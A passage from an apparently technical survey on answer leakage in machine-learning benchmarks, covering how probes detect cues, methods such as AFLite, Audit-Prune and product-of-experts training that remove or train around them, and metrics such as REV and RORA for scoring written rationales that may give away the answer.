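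**Repeated testing.** Those two results had the lowest p-values of four comparisons. Holm's correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, here $4\times0.017=0.068$, and the next adjusted p-value can't be smaller than that. Neither result is then significant at the 5% level, even without the correction for related runs. An auditor who tests 20 harmless inputs at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. When Gardner and colleagues tested all 28,000 words in SNLI, a 1% level would have flagged about 280 by chance, so they divided the level by the number of words, and many words were still significant.

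*Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) tested DistilBERT on sorting purchases into categories. With an ordinary random split, the model got 54.0% right when the same item text had appeared in training and 29.6% when it hadn't, for 43.8% overall. With identical texts kept on the same side of the split, it scored 40.4%. Duplicates therefore added 3.4 points to the overall score, so the 24-point gap between seen and new items greatly overstates their effect. As a control, the study also scored a baseline that always guesses the most common category and so can't benefit from duplicates. Its score hardly changed between the two splits.

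Exact copies are easy to find by computing a short fingerprint, or hash, of every item. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) does this in an audit of the UCR archive, a collection of time-series datasets, and also looks for copies with conflicting labels. It separately checks whether the same person, device or recording session appears in both the training and test sets, which hashing would miss. If so, a model could recognise the source instead of the class.

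A high score can come from a flaw in the test itself. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis hid one word in each item, asked a model to restore it, and treated success as a sign that the model had memorised the benchmark. On the tasks with two sentences, it succeeded 43–70% of the time. Much of this was copying, because the hidden word often appeared in the other sentence. When they hid only words that occurred nowhere else in the item, the rate fell to 23–35%.

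### From the result to the next check

| Result | What an auditor may conclude | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| A probe on one part scores near chance | this kind of model found no cue in that part | a stronger probe, or a few words of the hidden part restored |
| Each part alone scores near chance | a cue may still lie in the combination | a weak probe on a reduced version of the whole input |
| The score is reliably below chance | the labels are uneven, or the predictions are related to them in reverse | label counts, then a newly trained probe |
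| The score is well above the baseline | the visible part predicts the labels in this dataset | name the feature and ask whether the task explains it |
| A strong model does better where the cue is right | it may use the cue, or the other items may be harder | change the hidden part so that the correct label changes |
| A strong model changes its answer when the hidden part changes | it uses that part at least some of the time | unrelated pairs that share many words |
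| A strong model does well without the evidence, but a weak probe doesn't | it may know the facts or have memorised the items | newly written items |
| The score is significant but only just above the baseline | there may be a weak cue | remove duplicates, group related items, correct for the number of tests, and repeat on new data |

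## Finding the leaking features and removing them

To repair a leaking dataset, researchers usually need to know which feature leaks the answer. They look inside the probe to find candidate features, then change or delete each one to see whether the predictions change.

### Reading the probe

Linear models are the easiest to read. A logistic regression adds up a weight $w_f$ for each feature $x_f$ and a constant $b$ to get the log-odds of a label:

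$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=b+\sum_f w_f x_f$$

Raising a feature by one unit therefore multiplies the odds by $e^{w_f}$. If the word "nothing" had a weight of 1.5, each occurrence would multiply the odds that an answer is true by about 4.5. The weights are comparable only if the features share a scale, so auditors usually divide each feature by its standard deviation first. The model also splits weight between related features, as happened with the two negation features on TruthfulQA.

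A random forest has no per-feature weights, so its features are usually scored by Gini importance. Each branching point in a tree has an impurity of $1-\sum_k p_k^2$, where $p_k$ is the share of examples there with label $k$. With two equally common labels, the impurity is 0.5. If a feature splits these examples into two equal groups, with labels divided 90 to 10 in one and 10 to 90 in the other, the impurity falls to 0.18, a reduction of 0.32. A feature's importance is the sum of the reductions from its splits across the forest, weighted by the number of examples at each split and scaled so that the importances of all features add up to 1.

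In the forest that *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* trained on VSI-Bench's size questions, the average size for the object's type had an importance of 0.968, and the object's name had an importance of only 0.009. But the name determines the average, so if an auditor deleted the average, the forest might recover much of the same information from the name. Low importance means that the forest had little use for a feature given the others, so the feature could still leak answers once the others are removed.

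Deep networks need a different method because the effect of one word depends on the rest of the input. The gradient, which measures how much the output changes when an input changes slightly, can be zero for an input that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of $F(x)=1-\max(0,1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although setting $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

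Their solution, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$, which stands for the absence of information, to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1. This equals $F(2)-F(0)$, as it should, because the attributions always add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline. In practice, a program approximates the average using the gradients at 20 to 300 points along the line. If the attributions don't add up to roughly this difference, the program needs more points. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend word vectors of zeros as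 the baseline.

One test of the attribution method used a network that predicts what kind of answer a question calls for. Most of the attributions made sense, such as "how many" indicating a number, but the network also treated "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. A list of suspect words drawn up in advance would probably have missed that one.

Integrated gradients can miss a cue that lies in a combination of words. Take the earlier artificial dataset, where the label is positive exactly when one of the words "red" and "dog" appears without the other. With each word coded as 1 if present and 0 if absent, a network could compute

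$$F=x_1+x_2-2x_1x_2$$

When both words appear, the output is 0, the same as for the baseline with neither word. The gradient for each word along the line is $1-2\alpha$, which averages to zero, so both words get an attribution of zero even though deleting either one would change the output from 0 to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address such interactions.

Attributions also depend on the method. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the 1. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could be switched on, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between them somewhat subjective, but also argue that a few reasonable requirements single out integrated gradients within a broad class of methods. Other researchers later found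 counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four new sets of requirements that do single it out.

### Confirming the cue

Attribution only identifies a candidate cue. To confirm that the model uses it, an auditor can change the cue in the text without changing the correct answer, for example by replacing "charles" with another name. If the prediction changes, the model was using the name.

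Ablation, which deletes a feature everywhere, is quicker when there are many suspected features. Deleting the feature only from the test examples measures how much a trained model relied on it, although the score may also fall because the model has never seen text damaged in this way. Deleting it before training shows whether a model can do as well without it.

In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) found and removed leaking features in decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. A forecast is useful only before the ruling, but the public texts are judgments written afterwards, and they often hint at the result. The models received a summary of the facts and a short description of each claim, and had to predict whether the claimant won, lost or got some other outcome. The data cover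 33,158 claims, and the test set consisted of 1,128 of these, labelled by a human expert.

The best linear model used the 5,000 most frequent trigrams (three-word phrases). The researchers asked DeepSeek, a language model, whether each trigram plausibly revealed the outcome, without showing it the linear model's weights or the labels. DeepSeek flagged 200 trigrams, including "respondents failed to", and these were more likely than the rest to have very large weights in the linear model.

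A law professor and a doctoral candidate in law then independently judged 30 of the trigrams and agreed on 73% of them. DeepSeek agreed with the candidate on 67% and with the professor on 53%, which is hardly better than a coin toss. Watson and colleagues argue that an ablation needs to cover most of the strong cues but can include some false alarms. The table reports macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three outcomes, on a scale of 0 to 100.

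| Trigrams available to the model | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| all 5,000 | 62.27 |
| flagged 200 removed from the test texts only | 60.85 |
| flagged 200 removed before training | 61.62 |
| flagged 200 only | 56.07 |

The 200 phrases alone are enough to outscore two legal experts, who scored about 51 from the same summaries, but removing the phrases lowers scores by at most 1.4 points. Other phrases evidently carry much of the same information. Watson and colleagues conclude that models can find genuine legal signals once the leaks are gone. They may be right, but the loss could also be small because DeepSeek missed many of the revealing phrases. Removing 200 unflagged phrases of similar frequency and weight would have been a useful comparison.

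Some of the flagged phrases may also be legitimate features. For example, "unauthorised deduction from" has a large weight towards winning, but it looks like part of the name of a common type of claim about unpaid wages. The claimant knows the type of claim from the start, so a forecast could fairly use it.

### Filtering out predictable examples

An auditor who has confirmed a cue can sometimes repair the data by hand, for example by adding dishwashers of unusual sizes to VSI-Bench. When there are too many cues to fix by hand, the simplest remedy is to delete the examples a probe predicts most easily.

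The best-known early method is AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering), which *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced for a commonsense reasoning test of about 53,000 items. *WinoGrande* fine-tuned RoBERTa on 6,000 of the items, discarded those, and used the model to convert the other 47,000 into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text. AFLite trains many linear classifiers on random portions of the embeddings, and each classifier predicts the labels of the items it has not seen. AFLite then deletes the items that the classifiers got right most often and repeats the process on the rest until the dataset reaches a minimum size or too few predictable items remain.

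In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020), Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues applied it to SNLI and cut the training set from 550,000 pairs to 92,000. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| | Original SNLI | Filtered SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, both sentences | 92.6 | 62.6 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 48.5 |
| People | 88.1 | 77.8 |

The smaller training set explains little of the drop in accuracy, since RoBERTa still scored 88.3% after training on a random 92,000 pairs. But the filter used RoBERTa's embeddings, so the remaining pairs were bound to be hard for RoBERTa. People also scored ten points lower on them, and Le Bras and colleagues accept that the filter may have removed examples that were easy for legitimate reasons.

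Tests on other data give better evidence that AFLite removes shortcuts. After training on a more mildly filtered SNLI with 182,000 pairs, RoBERTa did better on all three parts of HANS, the challenge set that tests whether models rely on shared words. Its accuracy rose from 88.4% to 94.1%, from 28.2% to 46.3% and from 21.7% to 38.5%. Accuracy changed little on most other test sets.

### Iterative Bias Pruning

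*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* cleans VSI-Bench with a similar loop, called Iterative Bias Pruning, which uses the leak scores from the random forest.

1. Choose how many questions to remove in total, how many to remove at a time, and what leak score is acceptable.
2. Run cross-validation on the remaining questions and give each a leak score.
3. Stop if every score is acceptable.
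4. Remove a batch of questions with high scores. For numerical answers this can be a random draw that favours high scores, and for lopsided categories a selection that evens them out.
5. Go back to step 2 until the total is reached.

Retraining the probe after each batch of deletions prevents the auditor from replacing one leak with another. Suppose that 100 questions ask how many chairs are in a room, and the answer is 2 for 60 of them and 3 for the other 40. A probe that has learned this will guess 2, so the 60 questions get high leak scores. Deleting all 60 at once would leave 40 questions with the same answer, a worse leak than before. If the auditor deletes ten at a time and retrains, the two answers are equally common after two rounds, and guessing 2 no longer beats chance. This also deletes only 20 questions instead of 60. Le Bras and colleagues found a similar benefit with AFLite.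 RoBERTa scored 72.1% on SNLI when they filtered it in a single pass with a single model, compared with 62.6% after the full procedure.

The results for VSI-Bench come from the paper's first version. Pruning removed 30.7% of the questions overall, from 26.2% of those about the order in which objects appear to 36.8% of those about counting. That version reports starting from the full set of 3,056 questions, but VSI-Bench has 5,130, so either the pruning covered only part of the benchmark or the count is wrong.

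To test the pruned benchmark, the researchers used the LLaVA-Video-7B model that they had fine-tuned on 10,000 similar questions.

| Fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B | VSI-Bench | Pruned VSI-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| With video | 57.1 | 48.7 |
| Without video | 44.7 | 32.0 |
| Gap | 12.4 | 16.6 |

The score without video is now below the majority baseline of 34.0, which the paper gives for both versions. This is stronger evidence than a lower score from the forest would have been, because LLaVA-Video played no part in choosing the questions to remove. However, some of the leak probably remains. Fine-tuning raised the model's score on the pruned benchmark by 17.4 points with video and by 11.7 without, so about two thirds of the improvement didn't require the video, compared with over 90% on the original benchmark.

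### Audit-Prune

Namjoo and colleagues developed Audit-Prune to clean the binary version of TruthfulQA, and it removes whole pairs of answers. Each pair gets a score for how strongly it reinforces the pattern that the six-feature probe uses:

$$b_i=\sum_f|\beta_f|\,|\Delta z_{i,f}|\;\mathbf 1\{\Delta z_{i,f}\cdot\overline{\Delta z}_f>0\}$$

Here $\beta_f$ is the probe's weight for feature $f$, and $\Delta z_{i,f}$ is the true answer's value minus the false answer's, in standard deviations. $\overline{\Delta z}_f$ is the average difference over the dataset. The last factor is 1 if the pair's difference has the same sign as the average and 0 otherwise.

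For example, suppose true answers usually contain more negations and more words, and the probe's weights for these features are 0.8 and 0.2. In one pair, the true answer is two standard deviations higher on negation but one lower on length. The pair scores $0.8\times2=1.6$. Length adds nothing because the true answer is shorter, which goes against the trend.

1. Fit the probe to all the pairs and measure its cross-validated AUC.
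2. If the AUC is above the target, remove the pair with the highest score.
3. Recalculate the standard deviations, the average differences, the weights and the AUC from the remaining pairs, and repeat step 2 until the AUC reaches the target.
4. Go through the removed pairs and put back any that can return without pushing the AUC above the target. Repeat until none can.

With a target of 0.53, the procedure removed 403 of the 790 pairs and then put back 89, which left 476. The probe's AUC fell from 0.715 to 0.528 and its accuracy from 68.9% to 52.2%.

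Namjoo and colleagues also tried scoring the pairs once and removing them in that fixed order. The AUC never fell below 0.583, while the version that refits the probe reached 0.51 with 401 pairs left. A likely reason is that the original scores mostly reflect negation. Once the pairs with the most lopsided negation are gone, the probe relies more on other features, and the old ranking no longer identifies the pairs that matter. For a looser target of 0.60, the two versions kept about the same number of pairs (605 with the fixed order and 598 with refitting), so refitting mainly helps with the weaker cues that remain after the negation cue is removed.

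Fourteen language models ranked in nearly the same order on the pruned benchmark as on the full one, with a rank correlation of 0.915 (1 means an identical order). Random subsets of 476 pairs had an average correlation of 0.961, and 8% of them fell below 0.915, so pruning disturbed the ranking slightly more than random deletion usually does. This isn't necessarily a fault, because a model that gained the most from the cues should drop in the ranking.

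### Leaks that survive, and good examples that don't

As with SWAG, data filtered against one probe may still leak to another. Namjoo and colleagues used AFLite, which removes examples its classifiers can predict from embeddings, to cut TruthfulQA to 476 pairs. The six-feature probe still had an AUC of 0.603 on those pairs. The comparison is unfair to AFLite, because Audit-Prune chose its own pairs to defeat exactly this probe, but it shows that a dataset cleaned against a fairly powerful classifier can still leak answers through a feature as simple as negation. Filtering with a weak model can also leave shortcuts that a stronger model can use. When Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI with embeddings from an older, weaker model, RoBERTa scored 78.9% on the result, compared with 62.6% when its own embeddings had guided the filter.

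For the same reason, Audit-Prune's AUC of 0.528 can't count as an independent check. The 131 pairs with the style cues reversed provide a better one. Namjoo and colleagues trained nine classifiers on both the full and pruned versions of TruthfulQA, and five did significantly better on the reversed pairs after training on the pruned version. The one based on Llama-3.2-3B improved from 26.7% to 45.0%. On the pairs written without regard to the cues, none of the nine changed significantly. So pruning weakened the cues without obviously harming what the classifiers learned, but 45.0% is still worse than guessing. The six-feature probe, retrained on the pruned data, still got every reversed pair wrong.

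Pruning also removes good questions. Audit-Prune kept 78 of the 100 pairs in TruthfulQA's general misconceptions category but only 6 of the 22 about superstitions, 3 of the 16 about nutrition and 1 of the 10 about politics. With only six questions left about superstitions, the test has lost much of a subject it was meant to cover, although Namjoo and colleagues describe the pruning as broad because every category keeps at least one pair. The cue is hard to separate from the subject because so many truthful answers are negative.

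Rewriting the answers would preserve the subject matter, but someone would have to check that each new answer is still true or false as intended, and the new wording may introduce new cues. Pruning is easier to verify if the auditor takes some precautions. The most important is to test the cleaned data with a newly trained probe of a different kind. It also helps to compare the result with random deletion of the same number of items, report how many items each category lost, and keep the deleted items so that others can compare models on both the retained and deleted items.

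### Training around the leak

When the leak is in the training data and there is too little data to discard any, researchers can keep every example and change how the model learns from them. Namjoo and colleagues point out that this does not repair a test set.

The usual method is a product of experts. Researchers first train a "bias" model that can use only the cue, such as a hypothesis-only classifier. They then train the main model in combination with it. If $b$ is the bias model's list of probabilities for the labels and $p$ the main model's, *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019) combines them as

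$$\hat p=\mathrm{softmax}(\log p+\log b)$$

This method multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Training adjusts the main model to make the combined prediction correct. After training, the main model makes predictions on its own.

Suppose the hypothesis is "Nobody is sleeping", and the bias model gives contradiction a probability of 0.9 and the other two labels 0.05 each. At the start of training, the main model gives each label one third, so the combined prediction is the same as the bias model's. The push on the main model's score for the correct label is 1 minus the combined probability of that label. If the correct label is contradiction, the push is only 0.1, compared with 0.67 in ordinary training, so the main model learns little from an example that the cue already predicts. If the premise is "Everyone is dancing", the correct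 label is entailment and the push is 0.95. The main model therefore learns most from examples where the cue is wrong.

The mathematical justification assumes that, once the label is known, the cue and the rest of the example are independent. Then, for label $c$, cue $x^b$ and the rest of the example $x^{-b}$,

$$p(c\mid x)\propto p(c\mid x^{-b})\,\frac{p(c\mid x^b)}{p(c)}$$

If the labels are equally common, $p(c)$ drops out and the product remains. The assumption can only be roughly true of SNLI, where a word such as "nobody" is both a cue and part of the meaning the model has to compare with the premise.

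Researchers don't have to know the cue in advance. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) trains a weak model normally, then freezes it and uses it as the bias model. The weak model is expected to pick up whatever shortcuts the data contain, so it is in effect a small-model probe used while the main model trains. As with pruning, the main model can still learn any cue that the weak model misses.

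A recent test on SNLI found only a small effect. Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, reports that accuracy went from 89.30% to 89.10%, while the share of predictions that matched a hypothesis-only model's went from 49.85% to 45.00%. Despite the title, the method doesn't multiply predictions. It weights each training example by

$$w=\frac{1}{c^{1.5}+\epsilon}$$

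where $c$ is the hypothesis-only model's highest probability for any label and $\epsilon$ is a constant that prevents division by zero. An example on which that model is confidently wrong therefore gets a low weight, although a true product of experts would learn the most from it.

The fall in agreement is also hard to interpret. A perfect classifier would agree with the hypothesis-only model exactly as often as that model is right, and Mathew gives that model's accuracy as 45.8% in one place and 57.7% in another. If 45.8% is correct, the reweighted model agrees with the hypothesis-only model about as often as a perfect classifier would. If 57.7% is correct, even the ordinary model agreed with it less often than a perfect classifier would, so reducing agreement further is not clearly an improvement. On 150 test pairs that contain a negation and share many words, the reweighted model scored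 82.7% and the ordinary one 78.9%, a difference of about six pairs.

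## Scoring written explanations that may give away the answer

Many datasets pair each answer with a rationale, which is a free-text explanation of the answer, and language models can also write rationales on request. To compare rationales automatically, researchers usually measure how much easier each one makes it to predict the answer. A rationale that only states the answer, such as "The answer is True," gets the highest possible score because it makes the answer completely predictable, even though it explains nothing.

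Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, measured how well human-written rationales predict answers. They trained T5-Base, a 220-million-parameter language model, on two collections of crowdworkers' explanations. The explanations in e-SNLI are for the labels of SNLI's sentence pairs, and those in CoS-E are for the answers to CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Question" means the sentence pair for e-SNLI. On CoS-E, the model always sees the answer options.

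| Dataset | Question only | Rationale only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 91.0 | 97.7 | 98.7 |
| CoS-E 1.0 (three options) | 69.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| CoS-E 1.11 (five options) | 61.8 | 68.6 | 80.8 |

On all three, the rationale predicts the answer better than the question does. That alone isn't a flaw, since a good explanation should make its conclusion easier to predict. A useful score has to separate reasoning that supports the answer from text that merely states it.

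### Information beyond the question

A reader of a rationale normally has the question too, so the natural quantity to measure is what the rationale adds to it. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, supplied the measure by extending V-information, the reduction in uncertainty that a given class of models can achieve. For a question $X$, a rationale $R$ and an answer $Y$, the **conditional V-information** is

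$$I_{\mathcal V}(R\to Y\mid X)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X,R)$$

The first term is the uncertainty given the question alone, and the second is the uncertainty given both the question and the rationale. Estimating the difference requires two models, one trained with the rationale and one without.

Comparing the scores of a model trained on the rationale alone and a model trained on the question alone would give a different result from conditional V-information. Suppose half of the questions in a dataset ask whether A is heavier than B, and half ask whether B is heavier than A. Each rationale identifies the heavier object, which is A half of the time. Neither the rationale nor the question alone gives any information about whether the answer is yes or no. The difference between the two scores is therefore 0 bits, although anyone who reads both texts knows the answer. The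 conditional V-information is 1 bit if the model class includes models that can combine the two texts.

Hewitt and colleagues developed the measure for activation probes, to find out what a language model's deeper layers contain beyond the identity of each word. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) adds an upper reference point, the predictability achievable from the full input, so readers can see how much a score could improve. *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) applies the same kind of subtraction to chains of thought.

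However, conditioning on the question doesn't solve the leakage problem. In the example of the two weights, "The answer is True" also scores 1 bit.

### Three earlier scores

**RQ** (rationale quality), which Wiegreffe and colleagues used, is the simplest version. It uses accuracy instead of bits:

$$\mathrm{RQ}=\mathrm{Acc}(y\mid x,r)-\mathrm{Acc}(y\mid x)$$

In the table above, the human rationales in e-SNLI score 7.8 points and those in CoS-E 1.0 score 21.3. RQ does not correct for leakage. It also depends on how hard the questions are, because a model that already gets 91% right can gain at most nine points.

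**LAS** (leakage-adjusted simulatability) does try to correct for it. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, wanted to know whether a rationale helps an observer predict what a particular model will answer, so the target is that model's output $\hat y$, right or wrong. The observer, called the simulator, is another T5-Base. A rationale counts as leaking if the simulator can predict the output from the rationale alone. LAS averages the gain in accuracy separately over the $n_1$ leaking and the $n_0$ non-leaking rationales, then takes the mean of the two averages:

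$$\mathrm{LAS}_k=\frac1{n_k}\sum_{i\,:\,k_i=k}\Big(\mathbf 1[\hat y_i\mid x_i,\hat e_i]-\mathbf 1[\hat y_i\mid x_i]\Big),\qquad \mathrm{LAS}=\tfrac12(\mathrm{LAS}_0+\mathrm{LAS}_1)$$

Here $\hat e_i$ is the rationale, $k_i$ is 1 if it leaks and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 when the simulator predicts the output correctly from the listed inputs.

The equal weights keep a large leaking group from dominating the score, but they also give a small non-leaking group a lot of influence. By this definition, about 97% of the human rationales in e-SNLI leak, and about 85% of those in CoS-E. Suppose 970 of 1,000 rationales leak. If the rationales lead the simulator to get 97 more of the leaking items right and three fewer of the other 30, the gains are +10% and −10%, and LAS is zero. If every rationale leaks, $n_0$ is zero and LAS is undefined.

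The simulator also misses some leaks. Three of the researchers did its task on 600 examples, and they could infer the output from 87 of the 214 rationales it had classed as non-leaking. Hase and colleagues don't regard leakage as a fault in itself, because good human explanations often leak. They wanted to compare leaking rationales with other leaking ones, and non-leaking with non-leaking, and LAS still gives the leaking group half the total weight.

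**REV** tries to subtract the restatement. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, first build a **vacuous rationale** $b$, which only recombines the question and the answer. For the question of where mushrooms keep fresh, it would be "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." One model, $g'$, predicts the answer from $b$, and another, $g$, predicts it from $b$ and the real rationale:

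$$\mathrm{REV}(x,y,r)=\log g[r,b](y)-\log g'[b](y)$$

A positive score means the rationale adds information about the answer beyond the restatement, and a negative score means it points away from the answer. The average REV score over a dataset estimates $I_{\mathcal V}(R\to Y\mid B)$.

On ECQA, a more careful set of rationales for CommonsenseQA, REV ranked four sources of rationales in the same order as crowdworkers, but RQ and LAS did not. REV scored e-SNLI's human rationales at 0.075 and ECQA's at 0.794. Chen and colleagues attribute the low e-SNLI score to the fact that most of its rationales follow a template for their label, such as "A implies B", and contain no reasoning.

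$b$ contains the answer, which is a problem for REV. If the first model can reliably read the answer from $b$, no uncertainty remains, and every rationale scores about zero, whether good or bad. If the model can read it only some of the time, a rationale that states the answer more plainly gets credit for removing the remaining uncertainty. REV therefore works best where $b$ doesn't fully reveal the answer to a model that lacks the question and the options, as in multiple-choice tests whose options change from item to item.

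### How RORA works

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, use a small-model probe to find the leak and then train the scoring model to disregard it. They think of a rationale as a leaking part $R_L$ and a remainder, and want to measure only what the remainder adds to the question:

$$S(R)=I_{\mathcal V}(R\setminus R_L\to Y\mid X)$$

The two parts share sentences and sometimes words, so cutting one out cleanly is rarely possible. RORA approximates the result in five steps.

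1. Train fastText, the classifier that averages word vectors, to predict the answer from the rationale alone.
2. Compute how much each token contributed to each prediction with integrated gradients, then average each token's contribution over the whole dataset. Tokens above a threshold count as leaking.
3. Hide the leaking tokens and have a T5 model fill the gaps, once for each possible answer.
4. Train an evaluator on all of these versions, with a penalty for relying on whatever changes between them.
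5. Train a second model on the questions without rationales. The score is the evaluator's average gain in log-probability over it:

$$\hat S(R)=\mathbb E\big[\log p_\Phi(y\mid x,r)-\log p_\Theta(y\mid x,\varnothing)\big]$$

Here $\Phi$ is the evaluator and $\Theta$ the model without rationales. Both are tested on the original rationales, with nothing hidden or rewritten.

The first step relies on the usual argument that any words useful to a weak probe are probably shortcuts. Jiang and colleagues recommend a small, barely trained model that is poor at using context.

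For the third step, the T5 model learns to restore hidden words when given the correct answer, the question and the rest of the rationale, in that order. Giving it the wrong answer then produces a partly altered rationale. Suppose the rationale is "People can ride horses. The answer is True", with "horses" and "True" hidden, and the model is given the answer False. It will probably write "horses" again, because the question is about horses, but change "True" to "False". A low threshold is therefore fairly safe, because words that don't leak the answer but are hidden by mistake tend to come back unchanged.

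### Training the evaluator to ignore the leak

The penalty in the fourth step comes from **invariant risk minimisation** (IRM), a method for training a model on several versions of a dataset so that it uses only relationships that hold in all of them. If $\mathcal L^e$ is the ordinary loss on version $e$, the model minimises

$$\sum_e\Big(\mathcal L^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_w\mathcal L^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big|_{w=1}\big\|^2\Big)$$

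The number $w$ multiplies the model's outputs and is fixed at 1. The gradient shows whether a slightly larger or smaller $w$ would lower the loss on that version, and so whether the model is underconfident or overconfident there. If its confidence is right in every version, the penalty is zero. The constant $\lambda$ weights the penalty. Jiang and colleagues set it to 10, in a variant of the formula adapted to a model that writes its answers as text.

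Consider yes/no questions with equally common answers, and an evaluator that gives a probability of 0.9 to whatever the rationale's last sentence states. In the version rewritten for True, every rationale ends "The answer is True", but only half of the answers are true. The log-odds of 0.9 are $\ln 9\approx2.20$, and the gradient is

$$\tfrac12\times2.20\times(0.9-0.1)\approx0.88$$

The penalty for that version is therefore $0.88^2\approx0.77$ before multiplying by $\lambda$, and the version rewritten for False adds the same amount. An evaluator that ignores the last sentence and bases well-calibrated probabilities on the other facts receives no penalty in either version.

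The ordinary loss also discourages relying on the last sentence, since it is 1.20 for the evaluator that does so and 0.69 for one that guesses. If the rewriting were perfect, the leaking words would be equally common with both answers, and the evaluator would gain nothing from them even without a penalty. The penalty presumably matters because the rewriting is imperfect.

### Why masking is not enough

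The text around a blank can reveal the word it hides, so simply replacing leaking words with blanks may not remove the leak. For example, "Lincoln did [blank] ride" almost certainly contained a negation, because the positive sentence would usually be "Lincoln rode". In pilot experiments, Jiang and colleagues found that models learned to use such traces. They average each token's contribution over the whole dataset, rather than choosing tokens rationale by rationale, because the pattern of blanks can also differ between true and false answers.

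Using the masked rationales as a second version for IRM fails for a different reason. Suppose an intact leak settles the answer, and the remaining evidence alone makes it 90% certain. An evaluator can then rely on the leak when it is present and predict a probability of 0.9 when it is masked. Its confidence is right in both versions, so IRM does not penalize it, even though it still scores leaking rationales higher. IRM can discourage reliance on the leak only if the leak is present but wrong in one of the versions.

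A cruder option is to discard any explanation that contains a forbidden word. *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026) excludes explanations with terms such as "survived" or "expired" before scoring the rest. This rule is easy to check and catches plain restatements of the outcome. However, it would miss "the patient went home a week later", and it discards any good reasoning in the excluded explanations.

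### Results on StrategyQA

StrategyQA consists of yes/no questions, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, that require several facts to answer. Its human-written rationales are lists of those facts. Jiang and colleagues compared them with three artificial kinds: the same facts followed by "The answer is True" (or False), the bare answer statement, and a vacuous rationale. They also had four language models write rationales after seeing the correct answer, and paid crowdworkers to rate these from −1 to 3. "No safeguards" means plain conditional V-information with T5-Base, without the detection, rewriting or penalty.

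| Rationale | No safeguards | RORA (T5) | RORA (DeBERTa) | REV | LAS | RQ | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| human-written | 0.121 | 0.115 | 0.381 | −0.038 | 0.024 | 0.138 | – |
| human-written plus answer | 0.673 | 0.119 | 0.348 | 0.145 | undefined | 0.406 | – |
| vacuous | 0.505 | 0.043 | 0.026 | −0.005 | 0.131 | 0.376 | – |
| answer only | 0.673 | 0.038 | 0.024 | 0.147 | undefined | 0.406 | – |
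| GPT-4 | 0.501 | 0.283 | 0.474 | −0.066 | 0.161 | 0.316 | 2.69 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.412 | 0.253 | 0.459 | −0.083 | 0.215 | 0.311 | 2.32 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.155 | 0.100 | 0.232 | −0.035 | 0.084 | 0.121 | 1.16 |
| Flan-T5 Large | 0.102 | 0.061 | 0.132 | −0.013 | 0.027 | 0.071 | 0.39 |

The log-probability scores appear to use natural logarithms, in which 1 bit is about 0.69, so the bare answer's score of 0.673 is close to the maximum for a yes/no question. Without safeguards, the bare answer scores more than five times as high as the human-written facts (0.121). The safeguards reduce its score to 0.038 but barely change the score for the facts (0.115). Adding the answer statement to the facts hardly changes the RORA score, which is the desired result.

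None of the three earlier scores passes this test. RQ and REV both score the bare answer higher than the facts. LAS can't score the bare answer at all, because every such rationale leaks, and it scores the vacuous rationale higher than the facts.

RORA scores also depend on the evaluator model. The same human-written facts score 0.115 with T5 and 0.381 with DeBERTa, a stronger model, so a ranking can't mix scores from different evaluators.

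The safeguards lower the four language models' scores by 35% to 44%, but lower the score for human-written facts by only 5%. A model that has seen the answer probably tends to repeat it. One example that Jiang and colleagues print ends with "The answer: yes." After the correction, GPT-4's rationales still score more than twice as high as the human facts. They may be better explanations, since the human ones only list facts and leave the reader to connect them, or they may leak the answer in ways that fastText doesn't detect.

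### How well the scores agree with people

The workers first judged whether each rationale supported the answer. If it did, they rated how much it added beyond restating the question and the answer, from nothing (0) to enough (3). Three workers rated each rationale for the 229 test questions.

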